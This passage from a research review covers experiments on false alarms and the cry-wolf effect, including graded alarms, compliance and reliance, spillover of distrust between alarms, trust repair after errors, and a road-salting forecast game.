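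The experiments don't settle how people resolve such a conflict. The phishing results suggest that experience has more influence on behaviour, while the students trained to judge delays relied on the advertised figure. However, their training taught them to use a clue and didn't show them that the figure was wrong. No conflict arose in the chemical plant, because the students' estimates from practice were already close to the true values. A direct test would have to tell people one rate and then give them alarms that follow a different one.

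### Two grades of alarm

Bustamante and Bliss also built a version of their engine alarm that sounded equally often but had two grades. A yellow circle with the word "WARNING" and a low tone marked 84 alarms, of which four were true. A red circle with the word "DANGER" and a higher tone marked the other 16, of which 14 were true. The PPVs were about 0.05 and 0.88.

Thirty students used both versions, one per session and in varying order, after hearing how reliable each type of alarm was. They also managed fuel-like resources and, at busy times, steered by hand. To answer an alarm, they turned to a second screen, called up the engine's temperature and pressure, and then decided whether to reset the system.

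| Share of alarms answered | Ungraded alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 54% | 37% |
| True alarms | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms | 54% | 27% |

With the ungraded alarm, students answered true and false alarms at nearly the same rate because the two looked and sounded identical. With the graded alarm, they answered fewer alarms overall but many more of the true ones. The increase in true alarms answered was larger when students were busy, which is when operators most need help deciding which alarms to ignore.

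Grading the alarm raised the best strategy's score from 54 to 110 points a session. A student who looked into a true alarm and reset the engine gained three points, while ignoring it lost three. Looking into a false alarm and cancelling gained nothing on balance, and ignoring it gained one. The response threshold was therefore 1/7, or about 14%, leaving aside the time taken from other tasks. The ungraded alarm had a PPV of 18%, so the best strategy was to answer every alarm. With the graded alarm, the best strategy was to answer the red alarms and ignore the yellow ones.

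If students had always read the gauges correctly, their average response rates would have earned them about 44 points with the ungraded alarm and 92 with the graded one. Each total is a little over 80% of the maximum possible with that alarm, so the graded alarm helped because it contained more information, not because students came closer to the best strategy.

Part of the effect could come from the signals themselves, since a red light and a high tone may provoke a response from someone who has forgotten the percentages. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work suggesting that reliability matters much more than perceived urgency, but their design can't separate the effects of the two.

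### More grades, or fewer alarms

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether three grades of alert are better than two. They used 44 students in the chemical plant, who could not check the containers. All three versions of the alarm flagged the same 68 containers out of every 100 and differed only in how finely they graded the flags. The students had practised with feedback and then learned the true PPVs.

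| Version | Signal | Times it appeared | PPV | Times answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | red | 68 | 0.43 | 38 |
| Two grades | red | 16 | 0.88 | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 0.29 | 12 |
| Three grades | red | 16 | 0.88 | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 0.50 | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 0.18 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades of alarm than with one, and fewer still with three. They reworked fewer good containers, but they did not let significantly fewer bad ones through. In the table, students with two grades ignored about 40 yellow warnings, roughly 12 of them for bad containers, while students with the ungraded alarm ignored about 30 red lights, roughly 13 of them for bad containers. Students could see from the grades which alarms were probably safe to ignore, and they ignored those alarms even when the container was bad.

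Almost nobody responded to yellow warnings in the three-grade version. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students were treating yellow like green, which would make the device work like a simple alarm that sounded less often. If so, a simple alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well.

*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020, *Human Factors*) tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. The added alarm gave a red light only when the most finely graded version would have given a red or amber one. Its PPV was 0.69, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary ungraded alarm. Sixty students each used one of the four devices.

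Participants with the strict alarm responded to every red light and to no green ones. They made the best decisions overall and let the fewest bad containers through, although their alarm missed about seven of the 30 bad containers in every 100 and the ordinary alarm missed only about one. People let more bad containers through by ignoring an alarm they distrusted than the strict alarm missed.

When the alarm had three grades of warning, 10 of the 14 students ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and half answered nearly all the amber ones. The group did better than students with the ordinary alarm, but not as well as those with the strict one. An alarm with two grades was not significantly better than the ordinary alarm.

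Zirk and colleagues doubt that many manufacturers would build the strict alarm, since they could be held responsible for every danger it failed to signal. They see medicine as a possible exception. Many medical emergencies develop gradually, so a strict monitor would sound later but still catch them. In other fields, they consider three grades a reasonable compromise.

Other evidence counts against strict alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, studied alerts about aircraft coming too close to one another and found that missed dangers were harmful. An alert that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task done at the same time. Adding another level of alert didn't help. The chemical plant experiment may also make strict alarms look better than they are, because 30% of the containers were bad. Where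 danger is much rarer, most of a strict alarm's warnings may be false, and people could lose trust in it too.

### Grades when people can check

Grades can also help people decide where to look. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave 60 people either the ungraded alarm or the version with two grades. Half of each group could check a container by opening a picture and counting the marks, 15 for a good container and 16 for a bad one.

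People who could not check the signals responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings with the graded version, compared with about 70% of alarms with the ungraded version. Wiczorek and Manzey describe this as the cry-wolf effect shifting from alarms to warnings, where ignoring a signal is less likely to be a mistake.

When people could check, they checked 92% of the ungraded alarms and 92% of the yellow warnings, but only 37% of the red alarms in the graded version. They accepted most of the other red alarms unchecked, so they made about nine fewer checks per 100 containers with the graded version. It no longer reduced wrong decisions, since everyone checked nearly everything doubtful, but people using it completed more of the arithmetic.

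They also said they trusted the graded alarm more. Wiczorek and Manzey think a false warning from it reduces trust less because the message is only that the product is "possibly" bad, which a good container doesn't contradict. By the same reasoning, a confident threat of a shock should lose more credibility than a vague one when no shock follows.

But the advantage may not last. Among people who could check, trust in the graded alarm fell slightly during the session, while trust in the ungraded one rose. People with the graded alarm mostly checked yellow warnings, so they mostly saw the device make errors.

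### Recent confidence displays

Designers now build similar grades into automated aids that report their confidence in each judgement, but the benefits are less consistent than in the chemical plant. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students at Tsinghua University look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in pictures of baggage. They knew the aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of all pictures, depending on their group. One version marked each picture "Danger" or "Safe". A graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for the doubtful cases.

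At 70% and 80%, the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90%, people using the graded version were much worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Only about 16 of every 100 pictures carried a doubtful label at that level, so the labels could help with few decisions, and the hedged messages may have tempted people to overrule a good aid. That explanation is a guess, and with six people in each group the result may not hold up. In interviews, people with the 70% aid said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down.

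The percentages in this study are the share of all the aid's judgements that were correct. The PPV of a plain "Danger" message was 0.5 for the aid that was right 70% of the time and about 0.79 for the one that was right 90% of the time. Someone who takes "90% reliable" to mean that nine in ten alarms are true will therefore overestimate how often the alarms are true.

The format in which an aid expresses its confidence may matter less than where the display puts that information. In the experiments in *No effect of cue format on automation dependence*, people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave its confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a rating, and the format made no difference to how much people depended on it. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025)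 found that people used graded cues well only when the display merged them with the raw information. It recommends plain yes-or-no cues for displays that can't do this.

### When a low grade becomes permission to ignore

Whether grading helps depends on where the response threshold lies. If it lies between the PPVs of two grades, the label changes what a person should do. In Bustamante and Bliss's engine task, the threshold was about 0.14, between the PPVs of yellow alarms (0.05) and red alarms (0.88), so students who answered red and ignored yellow were right to do so. If the threshold lies below the PPV of the lowest grade, people should answer every alarm, and a label can only encourage them to ignore some.

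Ignoring the same engine alarm's yellow warnings would be dangerous if missed faults were much worse. The 84 yellow warnings included four of the 18 real faults, so answering them all meant 80 wasted checks to catch four faults. Ignoring them was sensible as long as a missed fault was less than 20 times as bad as a wasted check. It was six times as bad in the experiment but could be thousands of times as bad in a real aircraft, where a pilot who ignored yellow warnings, as the students did, would be making a serious mistake.

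A system-wide figure can have the same effect. Telling people that 40% of alarms are true should help if they had assumed that nearly all were false and the threshold for responding is 20%. Telling them that 95% are false, without saying how harmful a miss would be, may reinforce a habit of ignoring alarms even when a 5% chance of a true one is more than enough to justify a check.

Operators need to know what to do as well as how likely the danger is. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, studied airport screeners working with automated detectors that look for explosives in cabin bags. Their compliance depended on the probability that a flagged bag contained a target. Few flagged bags contain a bomb, so screeners who matched their effort to that probability would let most of them through. Huegli recommends giving screeners clear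 instructions whenever the probability falls below 50%.

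## Whether distrust spreads to silence and to other alarms

An airport screener who finds that most flagged bags are harmless may start to take the flags lightly, which is a loss of compliance. She might also stop trusting the machine when it passes a bag, which is a loss of reliance, or stop trusting the machine in the next lane.

### Why silence should keep its credibility

If people responded as Meyer thought a sensible operator would, false alarms would lower only compliance, and misses would lower only reliance. A detector that gives many false alarms may even deserve more trust when it is silent, because lowering its threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. The chemical plant students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 acted this way, checking almost none of the green lights. Meyer only implied that compliance and reliance were independent, and later researchers tested that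 stronger claim.

The best support for it comes from Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, supervised by James Bliss. Chancey had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was prone to false alarms for some and to misses for others. Everyone used a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable version. Lower reliability reduced compliance only in the false-alarm group and reliance only in the miss group.

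*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) also found that people adjusted to the two predictive values separately, in an experiment where 125 participants looked for threats in images with an automated aid while doing a tracking task. Schuler also pooled data from 22 earlier studies, in which people more often followed alarms without checking as PPV rose (a slope of 0.74) and more often trusted silence as NPV rose (0.89). The pooled analysis can't settle the dispute, because it did not relate trust in silence to PPV.

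### Looking over at the gauge

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed an experiment to detect what earlier experiments might have missed. They paid 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The needle left its permitted range in half of the 30-second trials, and the students had to press a key when it did.

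One group worked without an aid. For the other three, a computer voice spoke when the aid detected a failure, and the researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect. The table shows what each aid did over 80 trials.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 s |
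| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 s |

The students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect one, so misses did not reduce compliance. The aid in the middle row never missed a failure. Students who had it could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice alarm sounded, but their tracking suffered even before any alarm or failure. Their average tracking error was 243, against 182 with the miss-prone aid and 98 and 131 in the two groups without a faulty aid. They seem to have kept checking the gauge, and they tracked worse than people who had no aid.

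However, the loss of reliance appeared only in the tracking. When nothing was wrong and the aid was silent, students correctly left the key alone 92% of the time with the false-alarm-prone aid, 93% with the perfect aid and 82% with the miss-prone aid. A researcher who counted only key presses would have concluded that false alarms did not reduce reliance. The 92% comes from just eight silent trials per student, however.

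Distrust may not explain the students' wandering attention either. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students knew an interruption was probably seconds away and might have glanced at the gauge to prepare. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that these students took longer to respond, which is odd if they had prepared. They also suggested that so many interruptions were themselves disruptive, or that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole device as error-prone.

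Interruptions certainly slow people down whatever they think of the alarm, because they lose time picking up the task again. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft, in which higher false alarm rates worsened both tracking and working memory. This result is hard to reconcile with the article Colcombe published with Wickens a year later, in which an alert prone to false alarms helped people with a second task.

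### Meyer's own test

Meyer and two colleagues in Berlin later removed some of these complications. They asked 60 students whether a blurry picture contained the digit 3. Every picture in the aided blocks came with a red or green cue, so silence was as visible as an alarm. Students learned after each picture whether they had been right. To test the effect of PPV on reliance, the researchers gave half the students green cues that were right 90% of the time and red cues that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other half, they held PPV at 90% and set NPV at either 75% or 95%.

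The accuracy of the green cues (NPV) did not significantly affect compliance with the red ones, but the accuracy of the red cues (PPV) did affect reliance on the green ones. When red cues were right 95% of the time, students answered faster and more readily after a green cue that the picture held no 3. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, a green cue did not significantly change students' tendency to say "no target" compared with no cue, although the green cues were equally accurate for both groups.

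This result fits poorly with Meyer's original argument and with the idea that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. The researchers suggested instead that people dread failing to act on a real danger. Trusting a green light exposes them to that mistake, so any doubt about the device may make them check for themselves. The students in the chemical plant experiment who kept checking very unreliable alarms showed a similar dread.

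Those same students may have left the green lights unchecked because a green light was right 98% of the time (NPV 0.98) and checking meant leaving the arithmetic for several seconds. In Meyer's experiment, the green cue was wrong 10% of the time and the picture was already in front of the student. Perhaps false alarms undermine reliance mostly where silence is a little doubtful or where checking takes almost no effort, though no one has shown this directly.

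### One kind of trust or two

If false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, the two may depend on a single level of trust. Dixon and colleagues accepted that their data could not rule this out. A single level of trust would produce their results if reliance were more sensitive to it than compliance was.

A single level of trust can't explain both compliance and reliance if people comply more with one device than with another but rely on it less. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, looked for this pattern by having people search aerial photographs for weapons with aids whose reliability ranged from 0.55 to 1. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses did the reverse. Both of the smaller effects were statistically significant. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of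 Trust in Automation*, tested four models on a similar task, in which people looked for enemy targets in images, and concluded that only a model with more than one process could explain people's choices.

In these experiments, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. The results differ on spillover. Rice found it in both directions, Dixon and colleagues and Meyer found it only from false alarms to reliance, and Chancey found none. Spillover from false alarms has more support than spillover from misses and is probably real in some settings, but it was smaller than the direct effect on compliance in the one experiment that compared the two cleanly.

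### Whether trust carries the effect

These researchers all discuss trust, but most measured only behaviour. A person could respond less to a poor alarm because she has worked out that it isn't worth answering, without feeling any differently about it.

Participants in Chancey's experiment rated their trust in the alarm system by judging how well it performed, how it worked (its "process") and whether it was there to help them do what they wanted (its "purpose"). The researchers could therefore use a mediation analysis, which checks whether the alarm's error rate changes the ratings, and whether the ratings then predict the response among people who faced the same error rate. If both hold, the error rate may affect responses by changing trust. The researchers also put half of the participants in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group.

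*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), the article that followed the dissertation, found that false alarms affected compliance through trust. The evidence favoured the view that misses did not affect reliance in the same way. People watched the system more closely when it missed more events, but this apparently had little to do with their trust ratings. Chancey and colleagues therefore conclude that compliance and reliance are different behaviours but not two types of trust.

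In the high-risk group only, ratings of purpose linked false alarms to compliance, and ratings of process linked them to reliance. The second link is surprising because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance in this experiment. A weak link can still exist if another effect offsets it, and people do have a reason to rely on the silence of an aid that errs towards false alarms.

Chancey (2013) warned in his master's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, against assuming that trust is the main link between an alarm's errors and people's responses, and suggested that other variables might predict responses better. The later experiment partly supports trust as a link, at least for false alarms and people who feel they have something to lose. But mediation analyses rest on correlations between ratings and behaviour, and someone who has just ignored an alarm may also rate it as less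 trustworthy to justify having done so.

### Alarms on the same panel

Control rooms and cockpits have many alarms, and one alarm can affect how people respond to another. It can change what they believe about the present danger, or its past errors can make them trust the other alarm less.

*Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms* (Gilson, Mouloua and colleagues, 2001) reports how nearby alarms affect people's responses to an unreliable one. The researchers told people that a test alarm was true only 50% or 60% of the time and displayed it in panels of five to nine alarms, without saying what the others were for. Confidence in the test alarm, or the rate at which people responded to it, ranged from 23% to 97%, rising with the number of other alarms that were active. Neighbouring alarms raised confidence about 10% more than the same number placed up to three positions away. Alarms that came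 on together produced over 20% more "true" responses than alarms up to 32 seconds apart.

People were treating the other alarms as evidence about the test alarm, which can be sensible. Suppose the test alarm has a PPV of 0.5, and a neighbouring alarm sounds on 80% of the occasions when the test alarm is true and 20% of those when it is false. If both sound, the probability of danger rises to 80%, and if the neighbouring alarm is silent, it falls to 20%. But if the neighbouring alarm monitors something unrelated, the probability should stay at 50% either way. When Gilson and colleagues told people whether the active alarms had any functional connection with the test alarm, responses improved a good deal, but the number and position of the active alarms still had an effect.

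An operator may therefore ignore a true alarm because the alarms beside it are quiet, even though they were never meant to detect that danger. This is different from distrust spreading, because the neighbouring alarms had no record of errors that could lower trust in the test alarm.

### One bad aid among good ones

Distrust of one automated feature can also spread to others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver's trust is component-specific if she loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if she also starts to doubt the car's other automated features.

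Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judging each aid separately.

Such pooling can lead operators to miss real dangers when the less reliable alarm also sounds more often. Suppose a control room gets 90 alarms from one device, 9 of them true, and 10 from another, 7 of them true. The PPVs are 0.1 and 0.7, but the pooled PPV is only 0.16 because the reliable device sounds so seldom. With a response threshold of 0.3, an operator who tracks each device separately ignores the first, answers the second and catches seven dangers with ten responses. An operator who tracks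 only the pooled figure ignores both devices.

The airline passengers in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* generalized even more readily from one device to others. After a failure of the oxygen masks, they trusted the aircraft's other automated devices less, and in most cases their trust in those devices fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks. The devices were logically independent, but a passenger who knows nothing about aircraft might reasonably take a broken mask as a sign of poor maintenance, which would affect every device on board. The passengers were also only reporting their trust, which can change while behaviour stays the same, as the phishing experiment showed.

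### What makes people keep one record

People have the best reason to judge two alarms together when both depend on the same sensor, manufacturer or maintenance crew, because a fault in one is then evidence about the other. Gilson's participants responded to what they were told about functional connections, and the airline passengers seem to have treated the aircraft as the shared source.

The effect of adjacent alarms suggests that appearance and position affect whether distrust spreads, even when the alarms have no common source. A distinct look can also help people judge alarms from a single device separately. In the chemical plant, the poor record of the two-grade alarm's yellow lights did not make students distrust the red ones, but the students knew the PPV of each colour, which may have mattered as much as the colour itself. An operator who has to learn the difference from experience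 must remember which alarm was wrong each time, which is harder with two similar beeps and a second task to do.

Shared consequences are the least studied of the three. If two alarms both send a worker down the same staircase, she may remember the wasted trips better than which alarm caused them. She would then judge the alarms together because they call for the same action. After a new device's first false alarm, she would hold the old device's false alarms against it too, even if its sensor and sound were different. This is a guess based on the other experiments' results. Testing it would mean giving people two alarms that look different and come from different sources, then varying only whether they call for the same action.

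## Experiments on restoring compliance after false alarms

People who have stopped responding to an alarm may start again after a true alarm, or after its operators explain the earlier false alarms. Operators can also make the alarm sound more urgent, or persuade people that it is more reliable than it is.

### Explaining a false alarm

Breznitz devoted a chapter of *Cry Wolf* to attempts to restore credibility by explaining what had caused a false alarm. Most accounts of his results are second-hand. Mackie (2023) cites the book in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a UCL briefing note, and writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. She treats repeated false alarms separately, but thinks that explaining them afterwards can make people more tolerant of those too.

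The earlier example of the bluffing experimenter suggests when an explanation should work. The participant at first put the chance of a shock at 72%, and one cancelled threat cut this to 26% because she now suspected a bluff. Suppose the experimenter tells her that the shock generator had broken. If she believes him completely, the cancellation is no longer a reason to suspect him, and her estimate returns to 72%. But a bluffer could give the same explanation, so it should reassure her only if it would have been harder for a bluffer to give. Showing her the burnt-out generator would reassure her more than his word alone.

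An explanation can also reduce compliance further. If people are told that damp caused a sensor's false alarm and the damp is still there, they have good reason to doubt the next alarm.

Accounts of Breznitz's work give no result for a cancelled threat followed by one that comes true. In the bluffing example, a single delivered shock would more than restore the threat's credibility. A bluffer never delivers a shock, so the participant would know the experimenter was sincere and would put the chance of a shock at 90% the next time he announced one, higher than her initial estimate. Real people's belief in the threat might recover less, especially if the shock was milder than they had feared. People who distrust an alarm usually think it is often wrong rather than a bluff, and one true alarm is much weaker evidence against frequent error than against bluffing.

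### Misinformation and urgency

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, tried two ways to get people to answer unreliable alarms. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20. They told one group that false alarms would be rarer than they really were, gave another more urgent alarms, and used the third as a control. Both methods raised response.

The first method works by misinforming people, so its effect should fade as they gain experience. Suppose an operator is told that 75% of alarms are true when only 25% are, and she gives this claim as much weight as 20 alarms she has experienced herself. After 20 alarms she should expect 50% to be true, and after 60 alarms about 38%. If she answers alarms only when she expects at least 40% to be true, she will stop after about 47 alarms, which could happen on the first day in a busy control room. These figures are illustrative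 and do not come from the experiment.

Until then, the misinformation has made her worse off, because with a true PPV of 25% she should not have been answering. If her threshold were 10%, she should answer every alarm, but the true figure would be enough to justify that. Misinformation is therefore useful mainly when people won't act on an accurate figure even though they should. If they find out they were misled, they have reason to distrust both the alarm and the people who run it.

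An urgent sound doesn't require anyone to believe anything false, at least not explicitly. In 2004 one of Bliss's master's students at Old Dominion University tested whether urgency also works for spoken alarms. Forty psychology students reacted to alarms while doing several other tasks, in four sessions each. The experimenter altered the voice's acoustics to make it sound urgent or calm, and varied how reliable the alarm system was. After each session the students filled in a twelve-item questionnaire about their trust in the system.

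Students trusted the more reliable system more, as expected. They also reacted to alarms more appropriately when the voice was urgent, so urgency offset some of the harm done by unreliability. The reason is less clear, since a voice that sounds equally urgent for true and false alarms doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Perhaps the urgent voice made students pay more attention to the alarm task as a whole.

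The effect of urgent alarms may also wear off. If every alarm sounds urgent and most are false, people can learn that the sound means little. The experiment tested forty students over four sessions, so it can't show what happens after a few months on a hospital ward.

### How trust recovers after a fault

Studies of trust in automation show more clearly how trust recovers over time, because participants rate their trust repeatedly as they work. Most of these studies concern machines that do a job or give advice, so the errors are not exactly false alarms.

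In the experiment that began this line of work, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled by hand or left on automatic. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe how trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

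*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the dissertation from the same research, found that the effects of a fault on trust were spread over several trials. It also found that regaining trust is only part of regaining use, because use also depended on operators' confidence in their own manual control and on individual biases. Together with trust, these accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. An operator who became good at running a pump by hand while she distrusted the automation may therefore not switch back, even if she trusts it as much as she used to.

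Yang and colleagues measured how much people's trust in an automated aid rose or fell after each use. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, participants picked the picture they thought they had seen, received the aid's advice, and then made a final choice. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. After each pair, participants learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100.

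| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

One piece of wrong advice lowered trust about as much as three pieces of right advice raised it. In one version of their flood model, Sawada and colleagues assumed a ratio of eight to one. They seem right that errors affect trust more than successes do, but their ratio may be too large. With steps like those in the table, an aid has to be right roughly three times in four to keep trust steady. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

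In the second row, participants kept a wrong answer despite the aid's correct advice and lost a picture pair. This is the closest case in the experiment to a villager ignoring a true cry of wolf. Their trust in the aid still rose by 1.6 points, not significantly less than the 1.9-point rise when they took the advice. A true warning may therefore restore trust even among people who ignored it, although these participants lost only a picture pair.

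Participants' trust in the aid rose by 1.2 points when it confirmed a correct first choice and by 1.9 when it corrected a wrong one. If alarms work the same way, a smoke detector that goes off when the kitchen is visibly on fire will regain less trust than one that wakes people in time. Participants also forgave wrong advice more readily if they still ended up with the right answer. This suggests that false alarms damage trust less when they are easy to dismiss than when they make people evacuate.

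### Why recovery depends on how people learn

Two people can hear the same alarms and regain trust in them at different speeds. Suppose each starts with a belief of 0.5 that an alarm will be true. After each alarm, one moves her belief 30% of the way towards the outcome, which is 1 for a true alarm and 0 for a false one. The other starts a tally with one imagined true alarm and one imagined false one, adds each new alarm, and uses the share that were true as his belief.

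| Alarms heard so far | Belief if she moves 30% of the way | Belief if he counts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 false | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 5 false, then 1 true | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 5 false, 1 true, then 2 false | 0.18 | 0.20 |

After the true alarm, the woman who moves 30% of the way believes in the next alarm more strongly than the man who counts, although she believed in it less than he did before. If both have a response threshold of 0.3, she will answer the next alarm, but he won't until he has had a second true alarm in a row. Two more false alarms would take her belief below his again.

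The gap grows with a longer history of false alarms. After 50 of them, her belief is practically zero and his is 0.02. One true alarm then raises hers to 0.30 but his only to 0.04. A long bad record is almost permanent for someone like him, because he would need 21 true alarms in a row to pass the threshold.

His rule is better if the alarm's reliability never changes, since all the evidence then counts equally. Hers is better if the device has since been repaired or the danger has become more common, because she gives the most weight to the latest alarms. In that situation, a believable explanation could also help him. If he learns that the faulty sensor is gone, he can start a new tally, and one true alarm will then raise his estimate from 0.5 to 0.67.

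Researchers have built models of both kinds. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred, which is closer to moving part of the way. Yang and colleagues describe a newer model that Yang helped develop, in which trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve often used to represent tallies of successes and failures. They say it predicts people's ratings better than earlier models. It also gives failures more weight, which the simple count above does not. If each false alarm counted three times, the man in the example would fall to 0.06 after five of them, and one true alarm would lift him only to 0.11.

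Both people in the example find out whether each alarm was true, but someone who ignores an alarm often doesn't. A security analyst who dismisses a true alert may not find out for months that it was true, and meanwhile she gathers no evidence that could improve her low opinion of the system. By contrast, operators in Lee's pasteurization plant monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. Muir and Moray found the same pattern, although operators who distrusted the automation also preferred to do the job by hand. Operators who watch a pump can see whether it has become reliable, but people can learn this about an alarm only if they check it or if the danger is too large to miss. The chemical plant students who could check a container in eight seconds kept checking, even when nine alarms in ten were false.

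### Apologies, explanations and promises

Since about 2015, many studies of trust repair have used robots that make mistakes and then say something about them. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) distinguishes four strategies: apologising, denying blame, explaining why the error happened, and promising to do better.

Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants found that trust repair strategies had a small overall effect compared with no repair, according to a summary by the University of Michigan School of Information. Apologies and explanations were the most effective. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) reports that an earlier review by Esterwood and Robert had found no consistent effects.

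*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracks people's trust in a robot as it succeeds, fails and apologises on two tasks. Average trust started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered material, and dropped to 57.0 when it failed. After the robot put on a sad face and apologised, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On the next task, trust rose to 74.2 after a success, fell to 54.1 after a failure, and then rose to 61.0, recovering 34% of the loss.

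The apology after the first failure gained 8.6 points, and so did the success that followed it, so a single apology seems to work about as well as a single good performance. Recovery was weaker after a second failure, and other experiments suggest that it keeps weakening with further failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports Esterwood and Robert's finding that none of the four strategies fully restored trustworthiness after three violations. In a World Economic Forum article (2023), Esterwood advises making sure that a robot has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust.

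That limit is a serious problem for alarms, because students with the least reliable alarm in the chemical plant would have gone past three false alarms within minutes. Promises look particularly unsuitable. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repair strategies. If an alarm has a PPV of 0.1, a promise that the next alarm will be real will be broken nine times out of ten.

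The reason a robot gives for its error also affects how much trust it regains. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors repaired trust best and blaming a lack of integrity repaired it least. An alarm operator who says a passing truck shook the sensor should therefore regain more trust than one who admits that somebody triggered the alarm on purpose. But the truck explanation would work even if it were false, so operators have an incentive to invent external causes.

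The timing of an attempt to repair trust may affect what people do as well as how they feel. The same paper cites a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it had tried to repair trust after its error than when it had tried during the error. Most trust-repair studies collect ratings, so this is one of the few results here about protective action.

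## Weather decision games with false alarms

Forecasters could give fewer false alarms instead of repairing trust after them, and Roulston and Smith's model suggested they sometimes should. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the idea with a computer game about salting icy roads. The full figures are in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

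### Salting the roads

Each participant ran a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter nights, she saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, taken from records for two cities in Washington State. She could spend $1,000 of the company's money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so her response threshold was a 20% chance of freezing. Either way, she then learned how cold the night had been. Judging by the final balances, everyone started with $70,000. Participants who did well earned a few real dollars.

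LeClerc excluded 34 of the 388 students who took part, which leaves the 354 reported in press accounts. He removed people whose own temperature guesses were far from the average and people who salted every night.

One group saw only the temperature forecast. The other eight also had a "Decision Support Aid" that advised them each night whether to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how likely freezing had to be before the aid advised salting, and showed half of these eight groups the chance of freezing as a percentage.

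| Aid advised salting at | Nights it did so | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | False alarm ratio | Final balance if obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | 0.68 | $14,000 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | 0.64 | $15,000 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | 0.60 | $10,000 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.53 | $0 |

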